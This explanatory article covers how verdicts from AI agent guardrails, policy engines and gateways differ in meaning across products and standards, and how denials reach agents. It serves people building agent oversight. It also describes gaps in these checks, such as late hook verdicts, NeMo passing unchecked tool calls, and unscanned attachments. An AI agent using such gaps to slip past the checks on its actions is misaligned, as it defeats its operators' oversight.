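# Interoperability of verdicts across AI agent guardrails and governance tools

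## What a verdict is and who has to act on it

Organisations that let AI agents act on their systems usually place software in between to check each action before it takes effect. One product may scan an outgoing message for personal data, another may compare its recipient with a set of written rules, and a third may hold it until a person approves. The answer each product returns about the proposed action is called a verdict. Different companies make these products, and they have no common vocabulary. One returns the word "deny", another the value `false`, another a numeric exit code, and sometimes a product returns nothing. Interoperability of verdicts is the degree to which a verdict keeps its meaning when one company's tool produces it and another company's tool has to act on it.

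### Agents, tool calls and the software that checks them

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a sequence of actions, where a language model chooses the actions, their order and their number while the task is running. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (such as a function for sending email) and supplies the arguments (the recipient, body and attachment). Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step.

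Most checks that can prevent harm run after an agent requests a tool call and before the tool executes. At that point, the action is specified but has had no effect. The check can examine the type of action and its input data, but not its output.

A guardrail is a tool that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, often with a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "contains personal data". Kaptein and colleagues use the word only for checks that run inside the agent's own process, and treat external content filters separately. They point out that a filter can detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent read confidential deal data from a restricted database before writing it. This limit applies to both kinds of check.

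A policy engine is software that evaluates written rules on structured input and returns a decision. Two common ones are Open Policy Agent, whose rules are written in the Rego language, and Amazon's Cedar. Each returns the same decision when given the same rules and input. In introducing its own Agent Control Specification, Microsoft points out that such engines have no model of an agent's working loop. They do not determine when to consult them, what information to collect beforehand, or how to carry out the decision.

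A gateway is a server that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. If the agent has no other route, the gateway can forward a call, refuse it or hold it. Gateways are a natural place to attach human approval. Kaptein and colleagues describe human approval as an action that a governance mechanism invokes, since some other component still has to decide when to ask a person and what to show them.

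Each kind of tool examines a different part of the action, so organisations run several. Microsoft reports that its customers were combining classifiers, validations and custom checks throughout their code, and that every team had built some version of this.

### One action, from proposal to execution

Anthropic documents the full path from verdict to action for Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can attach their own checks, called hooks, to fixed points in the agent's run. A hook can be a script, a web service or a prompt to another model.

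Suppose the model proposes the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Before running it, Claude Code checks the call against two filters the user has set. Both match, because the call uses the shell tool and the command begins with `rm`, so Claude Code starts the user's script and passes it the command. The script finds `rm -rf` and prints a short structured answer with the decision "deny". Claude Code reads the answer, blocks the command and tells the model why, and the model continues.

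With the milder command `rm file.txt`, the same script exits without printing anything. Anthropic explains that the hook then has no decision to report and the call continues through the product's normal permission flow; the missing output does not count as approval. With `npm test`, the second filter does not match, so the script never starts. Neither command gets a verdict, although the script did check `rm file.txt` and found nothing to block.

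A hook at this point can return one of four decisions: allow, deny, ask (put the question to the user) or defer (pause the run so the calling program can collect an answer and resume later).

### The decision point and the enforcement point

In this trace, the script produces the verdict and Claude Code carries it out. Computer security has long-established names for these roles: the decision point produces the verdict, and the enforcement point carries it out by letting the action run or stopping it. The authorization literature calls them the policy decision point (PDP) and policy enforcement point (PEP). In the draft standard *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), the enforcement point both requests the decision and enforces it.

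A decision point cannot stop anything by itself. Anthropic describes a case in which a hook leaves its decision to a background process and exits. If that process prints "deny" after Claude Code has stopped reading, the tool call goes ahead even though the verdict was correct. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent decides whether to consult the policy engine, from enforced compliance, where every action must go through the check before it can run. They hold that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees.

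Legg and Dangerville observe that a large enterprise enforces its security policy in many places, including its mail and remote-access systems, and that configuring each one independently makes policy changes expensive and unreliable. A separate decision point can hold the rules in one place for many enforcement points to consult. Separating the roles also lets a customer buy decision points and enforcement points from different vendors. *Authorization API 1.0*, by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale for the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, specifies an interface for this purpose, which lets the two exchange requests and answers without knowing each other's inner workings.

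Separating a check from its enforcement requires both sides to agree beforehand on what a verdict means. When a programmer writes a check and its consequence in a single `if` statement, the next line of code determines what a refusal means. Once the two are in different products, only the verdict passes between them. The message must therefore make clear whether `false` means a broken rule or a broken database connection, because the enforcement point has no other way to distinguish them.

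Agents increase the number of receivers. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes a design in which one "reasoning plane" decides and four other layers, for network, identity, endpoint and data, each carry out part of the decision. Tallam also argues that agents need more outcomes than allow or deny, such as changing an action's arguments or escalating it to a person. The sender and receiver have to agree on each added outcome.

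In this arrangement, the receiver of a verdict has most of the responsibility. Gazitt and colleagues assume the decision point must trust the enforcement point, because the enforcement point is "ultimately responsible for enforcing the decision".

### Label, assertion and duty

Two tools can disagree about a verdict at three layers:

- The label is what travels on the wire: the word "deny", the value `false`, exit code 2.
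- The assertion is what the label conveys about the action, for instance that a rule forbids it.
- The duty is what the receiver must do as a result, for instance keep the action from running.

The assertion and the duty together are the verdict semantics. Apart from permission, three assertions matter most, and tools often run them together:

- Deny: the evaluation finished, and its result is that the action must not proceed.
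- Error: the evaluation did not finish, so it established nothing about the action.
- Abstain: the evaluation finished but takes no position, because no rule applies or the evidence does not settle the matter.

Verdicts that differ only in their labels are easy to reconcile. Claude Code treats exit code 2 from a hook that runs before a tool call the same way it treats a printed "deny", and an adapter between two products can use a lookup table to match equivalent labels. A lookup table is not enough when one label stands for several assertions.

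In the AuthZEN interface, a verdict is a single true-or-false value, and `false` means that the request must not go forward. In one example from Gazitt and colleagues, the enforcement point sends three requests at once. The first answer is `true`, the second is `false` because the resource could not be found, which the reply marks as an error, and the third is `false` with the reason that the person is a viewer of the resource. In another example, `false` comes with a request for stronger authentication, so it amounts to "not yet". An enforcement point that reads only the value will block all three `false` cases, as the specification requires, but the value doesn't indicate whether to retry, ask the user to log in again or give up. An accompanying field may distinguish these cases, but Gazitt and colleagues leave its format and meaning to each implementation.

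Numeric codes can be misread just as words can. In the same specification, an HTTP 403 status reports a problem with the request to the decision point and does not indicate whether the action is permitted. However, one of the sample replies is a successful response that uses "403" as the key for the reason an action was denied.

A larger set of labels reduces ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it. XACML, an access-control standard from the standards body OASIS, has four: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (which corresponds to abstain) and Indeterminate (which covers errors). The same missing fact can produce either of the last two. Suppose a policy's only rule refuses email to recipients marked "external", and the mark is missing from the request. If the rule's author has flagged the mark as mandatory, the result is Indeterminate. By default it is optional, so the rule doesn't match and the result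 is NotApplicable. The receiver then learns only that no rule applied, even though the recipient may have been external.

Even when the sender and receiver use the same label to assert the same thing, the duty it creates can differ. OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point, which behave as follows, ignoring any extra duties attached to a verdict.

| Verdict | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
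|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | lets the action run | lets the action run | lets the action run |
| Deny | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| NotApplicable | undefined | stops it | lets it run |
| Indeterminate | undefined | stops it | lets it run |

All three conform to the standard. They receive the same verdict with the same definition, but on half of the possible verdicts two of them do opposite things, and the standard leaves the third's behaviour to its maker. A reply in OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a mailing-list thread among users of the standard, describes further differences. After "Not applicable", some systems deny access and others consult another decision point. An enforcement point that sends a hypothetical request to debug its policies takes no action, whatever the answer. This freedom is deliberate. According to the same reply, XACML defines precisely when each decision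 arises but only some of what the enforcement point must then do. Legg and Dangerville's draft, which reworks XACML for newer data formats, still leaves the base enforcement point's behaviour undefined in 2026.

A deny verdict is a little less firm than the table suggests. A verdict can carry an obligation, which is a duty the enforcement point must fulfil, such as notifying an administrator. Under XACML, a base or permit-biased enforcement point denies access only if it understands the obligation and will fulfil it. Read literally, the text does not require an enforcement point that doesn't understand the obligation to stop the action.

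The same verdict can also require different actions within a single product. In Claude Code, a hook that returns "block" after a batch of tool calls stops the agent before its next call to the model. If a hook returns "block" when a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) is about to finish, the subagent keeps running and receives the hook's reason as its next instruction. The event name distinguishes the two cases, so an adapter that forwards only the word "block" leaves the receiver unable to tell whether the agent should stop or continue.

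### An email to an outside address

For example, an agent that manages customer accounts proposes a call to its email tool that would send a customer's file to an address outside the company. Three products, each from a different maker, process the call before the email reaches the mail server. A content guardrail scans the message and the attachment for personal data. A policy engine checks whether the company's rules permit this recipient. A gateway collects both verdicts and acts as the enforcement point, and it can hold the email until a person approves it.

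In the best case, software can act on a verdict without any shared theory of verdicts. Microsoft's worked example is close to this. A rule bars an email agent from writing to external recipients, the policy engine checks the address and returns "deny", and the software running the agent enforces that clear refusal.

This time the guardrail finishes its scan and finds nothing, and the policy engine times out.

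The guardrail's result might mean that the file contains no personal data, or only that the classifier detected none. The second claim is weaker, and detecting none in a customer file is slightly suspicious. The attachment could be a scanned page whose text the guardrail cannot read. Either way, the result has no bearing on whether this recipient may have the file. Only the policy engine was called to check that, and its timeout is an error, so the question remains open.

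The gateway still has to send the email, hold it or block it. If its adapter records the timeout as `false`, the log will show a refusal that no rule produced. If it treats the timeout as no objection, it will send the file on the basis of one clean scan. It could query the policy engine again, or pass the email to an employee, who would need to know that one check found nothing and the other timed out. Products have different defaults for a failed check, and the makers of the guardrail, the policy engine and the gateway may each have assumed that one of the others had handled this case.

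## What current guardrails, agent frameworks and gateways return

Even without the timeout, the gateway in the email example would have had a problem, because guardrails and policy engines can return different kinds of result. A content guardrail might report that the attached file contains a home address. This is a finding, which describes the content without specifying what to do about it. A policy engine might instead return an instruction, such as "block this email", which obliges the receiver to act and may include no description of the content.

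Some products return findings, some return instructions, and some return both in one reply. Vendors revise their reply formats often, so each format below has a version or a date. Where a vendor publishes neither, the description follows its documentation as of December 2026.

### Guardrails that report on content

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), checks text and images against filters that the customer configures. AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* documents the main call to the service (API version 2023-09-30). Each reply has an overall `action` field with the value `NONE` or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, followed by separate entries for the filters. An entry for violent content gives the classifier's confidence, the filter strength the customer chose, a true-or-false `detected` field for the finding, and the filter's own `action` field for the consequence.

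The filter strength determines which confidence ratings lead to a block. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at low strength blocks only content that the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence. Medium strength also blocks medium-confidence content, and high strength blocks low-confidence content as well. A sentence rated hateful with medium confidence therefore gets through at low strength but is blocked at medium strength.

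On June 16, 2026, AWS added an API call that returns scores between 0 and 1 and leaves developers to write the code that blocks, retries or asks a person. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that an agent may take dozens of steps for one request, each with a different risk, so developers need to choose checks for each step. AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* lists a `severityScore` for harmful content and for prompt attacks (text meant to make a model ignore its instructions), a `confidenceScore` for each piece of personal data, and no `action` field. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests, as one option, making the call just before a tool runs.

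Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's equivalent, also returns findings. In API version 2024-09-01, described in Microsoft's *Text Operations*, the reply gives a `severity` number for each category, such as hate or self-harm. The default scale has four values (0, 2, 4 and 6), but a caller can request all eight from 0 to 7. Microsoft's web page for trying out the service also shows "Accepted" or "Rejected", depending on which severity levels the user has allowed for each category.

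Google's Model Armor returns a `filterMatchState`, which is either `MATCH_FOUND` or `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, and a separate field that shows whether the filters ran. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* (API version 1), the filters for hate speech, harassment and similar content find a match when the confidence level is at or above the one the customer configured. Customers store these levels in a reusable template. An administrator can also impose minimum settings, known as floor settings, on every new or modified template in a project, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*.

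When a program calls Google Cloud's Model Armor directly, Model Armor returns information, and the program's own code determines what happens next. Model Armor can also run inside other Google services, such as Vertex AI, and block requests there.

Lakera, another guardrail vendor, returns decisions and confidence levels from separate web addresses. Its *Guard Results API Endpoint* describes the address that returns each detector's confidence level without deciding whether to flag the content. Customers can use it to study old conversations and calibrate thresholds. Lakera advises against using it for security decisions in a running application, because customers then can't control their defences through policies.

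### Frameworks and gateways that return a decision

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open software library, calls each check a rail. NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* (December 2026) requires any rail with a manifest to return `allow`, `block` or `transform`. Earlier versions also accepted a bare true, false or number and converted it into a decision. NVIDIA removed the conversion because `True` could mean "safe" in one rail and "blocked" in another. A rail that produces a score now compares it with a threshold itself and returns the decision. The rail's author can attach the score as evidence, but NVIDIA tells developers not to make the decision depend on that evidence.

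NeMo can also run all the relevant rails on a conversation without asking the main model for a response. Gitpedia, which mirrors software changelogs, dates this method to version 0.21.0 of March 12, 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails*, the combined `status` is `PASSED`, `MODIFIED` or `BLOCKED`.

Claude Code hooks also return instructions, but "deny" has more force than "allow". Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's "deny" stops the tool call even when the user has turned off permission prompts. A hook's "allow" cannot override a deny rule in the user's settings. An adapter can therefore treat "deny" as final, but "allow" means only that this hook permits the call.

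Among gateways, agentgateway has one of the clearer formats. It handles traffic in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, and can ask an outside policy server about each call. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* (configuration version v1alpha1) lists three outcomes the server can return: pass, mutate (forward the call with changed content) and deny. When a call is denied, the agent's side receives an error, never the word "deny", and the error number depends on the policy server's reason code. The code `PERMISSION_DENIED` becomes error −32001, while `UNKNOWN` becomes "Internal error", which a client would normally take for a malfunction.

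The gateway in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents, has no verdict field. Customers can attach an interceptor, a small program that receives each request before the tool does. In the format documented in AWS's *Types of interceptors* (output version 1.0), the interceptor returns either a request to forward or a substitute response. The gateway sends a substitute response back immediately, and the tool never runs. AWS's sample response has HTTP status 200, the code for success. An interceptor that returned a stored answer would produce the same kind of message, so a refusal in this form looks like an ordinary result unless the interceptor's author explains it in the text.

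LiteLLM is a gateway between applications and many companies' models, and it can send content to Model Armor for checking. Since version 1.92.0, it has also sent attached documents. If Model Armor reports a match in a document, LiteLLM rejects the whole request with HTTP status 400. Attached images pass through unscanned because the Model Armor interface that LiteLLM uses for attachments does not support them.

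| Tool | Version or date | Field that carries the verdict | Values | Finding or instruction | Who sets the threshold or rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, ApplyGuardrail | API 2023-09-30 | `action`; `detected` for each filter | `NONE`, `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`; true, false | Both | Customer, through filter strength |
| Bedrock Guardrails, InvokeGuardrailChecks | June 16, 2026 | `severityScore`, `confidenceScore` | 0 to 1 | Finding | Developer of the calling application |
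| Azure AI Content Safety | API 2024-09-01 | `severity` for each category | 0, 2, 4, 6 or 0 to 7 | Finding | Developer of the calling application |
| Google Model Armor, direct call | API v1, December 2026 | `filterMatchState` | `MATCH_FOUND`, `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | Finding | Owner of the template, above any floor settings |
| Lakera, results address | December 2026 | Confidence level for each detector | A range of levels | Finding | Customer, when calibrating a policy |
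| NeMo Guardrails, single rail | December 2026 | `decision` | `allow`, `block`, `transform` | Instruction | Author of the rail |
| NeMo Guardrails, combined check | Added March 12, 2026 | `status` | `PASSED`, `MODIFIED`, `BLOCKED` | Instruction | Authors of the rails |
| Claude Code, hook before a tool call | December 2026 | `permissionDecision` | allow, deny, ask, defer | Instruction | Author of the hook |
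| agentgateway | v1alpha1 | Policy server's outcome | pass, mutate, deny | Instruction | Operator of the policy server |
| Bedrock AgentCore | Output version 1.0 | None; a substitute response stops the call | Present or absent | Instruction | Author of the interceptor |
| LiteLLM with Model Armor, documents | Since v1.92.0 | HTTP status | 400, or the request continues | Instruction | Owner of the Model Armor template |

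The following three pairs show what goes wrong when an adapter treats similar-looking values as equivalent.

### A severity score and a true-or-false flag

Suppose an adapter has to convert a violence severity of 4 from Azure into a value for Bedrock's `detected` field. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* defines that field as whether the content breaches the guardrail's configuration, so the flag reflects a threshold that Azure's number doesn't include. In AWS's example, text with low confidence sets `detected` to true because the filter is at high strength. The same text would not breach the configuration at medium strength.

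No cut-off the adapter picks on one scale can reproduce the other, because the two scales measure different things. Azure's number rises with the severity of the content, as Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* explains for the older 2023-10-01 version. Bedrock's confidence level rises with the likelihood that the content is harmful. A clear but mild insult could score low on severity and high on confidence, and an ambiguous sentence that might be a death threat could do the reverse. AWS's older call reports confidence for harmful content, but the call it added in June 2026 reports severity.

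Scores can also run in opposite directions. A higher `severityScore` from AWS means worse content, while one of NVIDIA's sample rails computes a safety score and blocks anything below 0.7. An adapter that applied the rule "block above 0.7" to both would block the texts that NVIDIA's rail scored as safest.

Companies that build on Azure's severity scores apply different thresholds. LangWatch, a tool for testing AI applications, counts content as unsafe when its score reaches a threshold, which by default is 1, the lowest non-zero score. The gateway maker WSO2 lets customers set a threshold for each category and blocks content that exceeds it. If both thresholds are set to 4, a text that scores exactly 4 is unsafe under LangWatch's rule but does not exceed WSO2's threshold.

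If Bedrock returns `detected` as true, the corresponding Azure severity could be anything above zero, so a receiver that treats severities 2 and 6 differently has no basis for choosing between them.

### A match and an intervention

Model Armor's `MATCH_FOUND` is a finding, and its closest equivalent in Bedrock is `detected` rather than `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, although `MATCH_FOUND` and `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` both look like the failing result of a pass/fail check.

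AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode that lets customers try out a filter without affecting users. In the sample reply, `detected` is true because the filter found violence, but `action` is `NONE` because the customer configured it that way. An adapter that reads only `action` would report the text as clean. An adapter that reads only `detected`, and blocks whenever it is true, would stop traffic that the customer chose to let through during the trial.

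Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API* lets customers choose between "inspect only", where the service takes no action on a request, and "inspect and block", which applies if the setting is left unspecified. A receiver that gets only `MATCH_FOUND` cannot tell which mode the customer selected.

`MATCH_FOUND` has a further meaning when Model Armor handles personal data. In an inspection, it means that the filter found at least one item of personal data. If the customer has asked Model Armor to remove personal data, it means that the service has removed some. In that second case, a gateway that blocks on every match would refuse a message that Model Armor had already made safe to send.

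The overall field is `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` whether a Bedrock guardrail blocks a text or only masks parts of it, for instance by replacing a person's name with the tag `{NAME}`. The receiver has to read the filter entries to find out which happened. The calling program also has to use the replacement text that the guardrail returns, since it still has the original and could send that instead.

A gateway can misreport a guardrail's finding as an instruction to block, as LiteLLM does with Model Armor. When Model Armor reports a match in a document, LiteLLM rejects the request with the message "Content blocked by Model Armor", even though the Model Armor reply inside that message contains only `MATCH_FOUND`. An engineer trying to learn why a customer's document never arrived could spend a long time searching Google Cloud for a blocking rule that is in LiteLLM.

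### `PASSED` and "pass"

NeMo's `PASSED` and agentgateway's "pass" are nearly the same word, and both let processing continue. They can differ in whether anything examined the action.

When agentgateway consults a policy server about a tool call, it sends the tool's name and arguments. In the email example, these would include the recipient's address and the attachment, so "pass" means the server allowed this particular call. The gateway consults the server only about the kinds of request its operator has listed, and other requests go ahead without any outcome from the server.

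NeMo's combined check covers user and assistant messages. NVIDIA notes that the check never runs the rails for tool calls, even when the customer has configured them. If a developer submits a conversation that ends with a call to the email tool, `PASSED` applies to the surrounding messages, not to the call. The check also returns `PASSED` when the conversation contains no user or assistant messages or the caller supplies an empty list of rail types. On one of NeMo's two engines, a check of the assistant's output returns `PASSED` if there is no output. NVIDIA therefore advises developers who need proof that a message was checked to confirm beforehand that it exists and is not empty.

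Rewritten messages can cause a similar misunderstanding. If a check covers both the user's message and the assistant's answer, and a rail changes only the user's message, the status is still `PASSED` because NeMo compares only the assistant's text with the original.

NVIDIA's NeMo Platform, which offers guardrail checks over a network, uses different names from the library. It returns `success`, `blocked` or `unknown`, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail check request* (version 2 of the interface). A developer moving from the library to the platform has to match `success` to `PASSED` and has no equivalent for `MODIFIED`.

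### Why a finding needs a policy

A finding becomes an instruction when someone adds a rule about what to do with it. The rule cannot come from the content, because the same finding can justify different actions. If a guardrail correctly finds a home address in an attachment, the company may want to stop the email when it is going to a stranger but send it when the customer has asked for a copy.

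The threshold also depends on facts that no classifier has. Suppose a guardrail returns the probability *p* that a file contains data that must not leave the company, and that its probabilities are accurate. Let *M* be the cost of sending such a file and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Sending the file has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when

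*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a leak is 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked email, the threshold falls to 0.05. With a score of 0.3, a shop that sends order confirmations might reasonably send the file, while a hospital blocks it. The guardrail can supply *p*, but *M* and *F* depend on the organisation. The formula does not apply directly to a severity score, because that isn't a probability.

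Many vendors choose a default threshold for their customers. NeMo's settings for personal data have a default threshold of 0.2. If a call to Lakera's results endpoint does not name a project, the service runs every detector at its highest sensitivity. Such defaults help small teams that have no time to measure error rates, and the vendor has probably seen more examples than the team has. But the vendor does not know how much a leak or a blocked email would harm a particular customer. A customer who keeps the default adopts the vendor's policy, perhaps without realizing it.

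Ownership of a decision is harder to trace when one product makes the finding and another acts on it. According to Bifrost, a gateway that can enforce Model Armor results, the template with the detection settings stays in Google Cloud, while Bifrost selects when to call Model Armor and then blocks or rewrites the message. In a large company, one team may manage the template and another the gateway. If the first team lowers the confidence level to collect more borderline cases for study, Model Armor will report more matches and the gateway will block more messages, even though neither team decided to block them. To prevent this, someone has to own the whole rule, from the score that counts as a match to what happens to the message.

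## Deny as prohibition and deny as missing permission

Suppose the company in the email example has settled its rules, and this time the policy engine returns "deny" instead of timing out. The gateway must block the email, but the verdict alone doesn't show whether the agent should drop the task, ask a manager, log in again or wait until tomorrow. That depends on the reason for the denial.

Unlike a timeout, a deny is the result of a completed evaluation. It applies to one proposed action under the conditions at the time, so a later evaluation of the same action can have a different result.

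### Four kinds of deny

| Kind | In the email example | What could change the answer | What the receiver may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A rule forbids sending customer files outside the company | A change to the rule, or an exception it provides for | Stop and report the refusal |
| Missing permission | No rule allows this agent to write to outside addresses | A grant from the owner of the policy | Ask for the grant |
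| Missing credential | The agent's login does not cover outside mail, but its user could approve wider access | Wider access or a stronger login | Authenticate, then submit the call again |
| Used-up quota | The agent has reached its daily limit of outside emails | The next day, or a larger quota | Wait |

Prohibition and missing permission are easy to confuse because many policy engines refuse anything that no rule permits. If an administrator adds a rule that lets account managers write to outside addresses, an email that only lacked permission will go through, but a prohibited email may still be blocked. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin et al., 2026) points out that in Cedar, for example, a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one. An agent that mistakes a prohibition for a missing permission may ask a manager to approve something the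 company has already ruled out. An agent that makes the opposite mistake gives up on a task the manager would have approved.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give an exact condition for allowing a tool call. Their system checks each call against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A policy has three types of rule: permits, requirements (such as "the customer has confirmed this exchange") and forbids. Considering only the rules that apply to the call, the system returns

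allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no evaluation error).

If any of the four parts is false, the system returns `deny`. The call lacks permission when no permit holds, and the policy prohibits it when a forbid holds. If a requirement is unmet, the agent may be able to meet it, for example by asking the customer to confirm. An evaluation error also produces `deny`, but it is not a deny as defined here.

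Several parts can fail at once, so a verdict that reports only one of them can mislead. For example, an agent told only that a confirmation is missing will ask the customer for it, then find that the ticket was non-refundable anyway.

In tests on simulated customer-service tasks, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. The policy would have ruled out only 313 of them even with the customer's approval and every other condition met. Authority was missing for 572, including 338 that would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation. In 411 cases, the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it. Some calls fall into more than one group. The proportions depend on the policies and the fairly small models tested, but they suggest that a receiver that treats every deny as final will often give up too early.

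The type of rule that blocked a call doesn't reliably show whether the deny was a prohibition or a missing permission. The policies in these tests express every prohibition as a requirement, so they contain no forbids. An adapter that classified denies by rule type would report all 313 prohibited calls as unmet requirements, and the agent might then look for a way to meet them.

Joshi and colleagues built AgenticRei, a policy engine with separate values for the first two kinds: PROHIBIT when a rule forbids the action, and DEFAULT-DENY when nothing permits it. However, the engine also returns DEFAULT-DENY after a timeout or an internal exception, so an agent could ask an administrator for a grant when the actual problem is a network fault. A PROHIBIT can also have exceptions. In one of their examples, a company forbids exporting regulated data, but a higher-priority rule lets an agent export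 it with a credential from the company's compliance authority. For an agent that can get this credential, the prohibition works like a missing credential. If the verdict doesn't include the exception, the agent can't know it exists, and stopping is the safer response.

Waiting only helps if a quota renews. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a gateway that limits how often agents can call tools. An agent that has spent its budget might reasonably wait for more, but an unknown agent has no budget until someone grants it one, so it could wait forever. An agent can sometimes make a smaller request instead, if the task allows it. Sankar and colleagues describe an account that has spent 60 units of a budget of 100. A request for 70 more fails, but a request for 40 would fit.

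Developers can also decide in advance what an agent should do after a deny. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of operation and lets developers choose from four ways of handling them through the agent's instructions. In "Ask" mode, the agent asks the user for the missing permission. In another mode, it retries until the system has set the permissions automatically. *AC4A* rates "Ask" and "Skip", used with manually created user permissions, as the most secure choice because the user keeps full control. The refusal message describes only the denied access, while the agent's instructions specify what it should do next.

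### ERC-8354: a decision and its kind

The draft standard *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) distinguishes a prohibition from a missing permission in the verdict itself. It comes from Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs known as contracts, and proposes a format for verdicts on agents' actions when the policy has to stay secret. Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad compare this to a corporate expense card, where the card network applies its fraud rules to every purchase but doesn't publish them, because a published rule would show fraudsters what to avoid.

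Under the proposal, a policy engine evaluates the agent's action outside the blockchain and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it applied the registered rules correctly, without revealing them. A contract called a guard checks the proof before the action runs. The verdict has a `decision` field, which is 1 for allow and 0 for deny, and a `policyKind` field with four possible values.

| `policyKind` | Meaning | Required `decision` |
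|---|---|---|
| 0, allowed | The policy permits what the agent proposed | 1 |
| 1, denied | At least one rule forbids it | 0 |
| 2, not permitted | No rule forbids it, but none permits it either | 0 |
| 3, could not evaluate | The engine was unable to apply the policy | 0 |

Fatonie and colleagues add the second field because a single bit "collapses every refusal into a single 'denied'". They argue that a receiver that controls an irreversible action needs to handle "a rule refused this" and "no rule authorized this" differently. In the *ERC-8354* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one of them confirms that both cases used to produce the same generic denial.

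The decision and kind fields can contradict each other. Of the eight possible combinations, only the four in the table are valid, and the guard must reject the rest. It must make this check before its other eight checks, because one of those could hide the contradiction. For example, if a verdict had decision 0 but the kind "allowed", a guard that looked at the decision first would report an ordinary refusal, and nobody would notice that the verdict was malformed. In a test that Ethereum publishes with the proposal, a verdict has decision 1 and the kind "not permitted", and its policy owner has been shut down. The guard has to report the mismatch, even though the shutdown alone would be enough to reject the verdict.

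The proof covers both fields, so a policy engine cannot attach a kind that its evaluation didn't produce. The proof guarantees that the engine ran the registered rules, but the rules may still be bad. For example, a policy owner who registers "always allow" will still get valid proofs.

The four values don't cover everything in the earlier table. A missing credential and a used-up quota have no value of their own, and which value they produce depends on how the rule is written. "Forbid more than 50 outside emails a day" gives "denied" for the fifty-first email, while "permit up to 50" gives "not permitted". In both cases the agent only needs to wait until the next day, but it can't learn that from either value, and it can't look up a secret rule. Fatonie and colleagues accept that a rejected agent cannot see why it was rejected, and suggest that policy owners disclose the rules privately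 to auditors.

The guard makes little use of the distinction, since it returns the same error, `VerdictDenied`, for every well-formed refusal. Software that submits a verdict already has its kind, but a log that records only the error name loses it. The kind field is more useful outside the blockchain, where an agent can show a refusal to its operator. It also leaves room for more kinds. When a reader in the *ERC-8354* thread asked for a "hold" verdict, the reply was that a hold doesn't authorize anything, so it would be a fifth kind with decision 0.

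### How a refusal gets back to the agent

Even a well-defined deny can lose its meaning on the way back to the model. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client on the agent's side sends each tool call to a server on the tool's side. A refusal can return in three forms, none of which was designed specifically for a policy's deny.

- A protocol error reports a problem with the request itself, such as an unknown tool or a malformed message. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client may show it to the model but doesn't have to. The documentation for the official TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, describes it as a response "the model never sees".
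- A tool result with the field `isError` set to true reports that a tool failed, for instance because a date was in the wrong format. The client should show it to the model.
- An HTTP status reports an authorization problem to the client: 401 if the access token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token's permissions are insufficient.

Products and draft standards return the same deny in different forms. According to Cerbos' *MCP authorization standards*, the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group is drafting rules for MCP that return a deny as a protocol error. Cerbos, which sells a policy engine, approves of this because the tool then cannot run. But if the client hides protocol errors, the model won't learn why the call failed. Cerbos' *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy* describes a gateway that ends a denied request with a 403. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai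 and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of three programs for running agents, and in these the model receives a denial as ordinary tool-result text, in the same form as a tool error.

HTTP handles denials best when a credential is missing. A server can add the code `insufficient_scope` to a 403 and list the permissions the call needs. The client then requests a new token with those permissions and tries again. The Model Context Protocol's authorization specification limits this to a few attempts, after which the client should treat the failure as permanent. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, contrasts `insufficient_scope` with a code from a separate standard, `insufficient_user_authentication`, which a server sends with a 401 when it requires a stronger or more recent login. A client that confuses the two codes would request wider permissions when its user only needed to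 log in again.

Client software also has to handle the two kinds of denial differently. The MCP Ruby SDK's *Re-run OAuth flow on 403 insufficient_scope (step-up)* explains that the library used to start the login process only after a 401. When a 403 meant that wider permissions were needed, the library passed it on as a plain error and the operation failed permanently, even though the user could have approved them. If a gateway uses 403 for prohibitions, a client that reads only the status code might make the reverse mistake and ask the user to approve wider access, which would make no difference.

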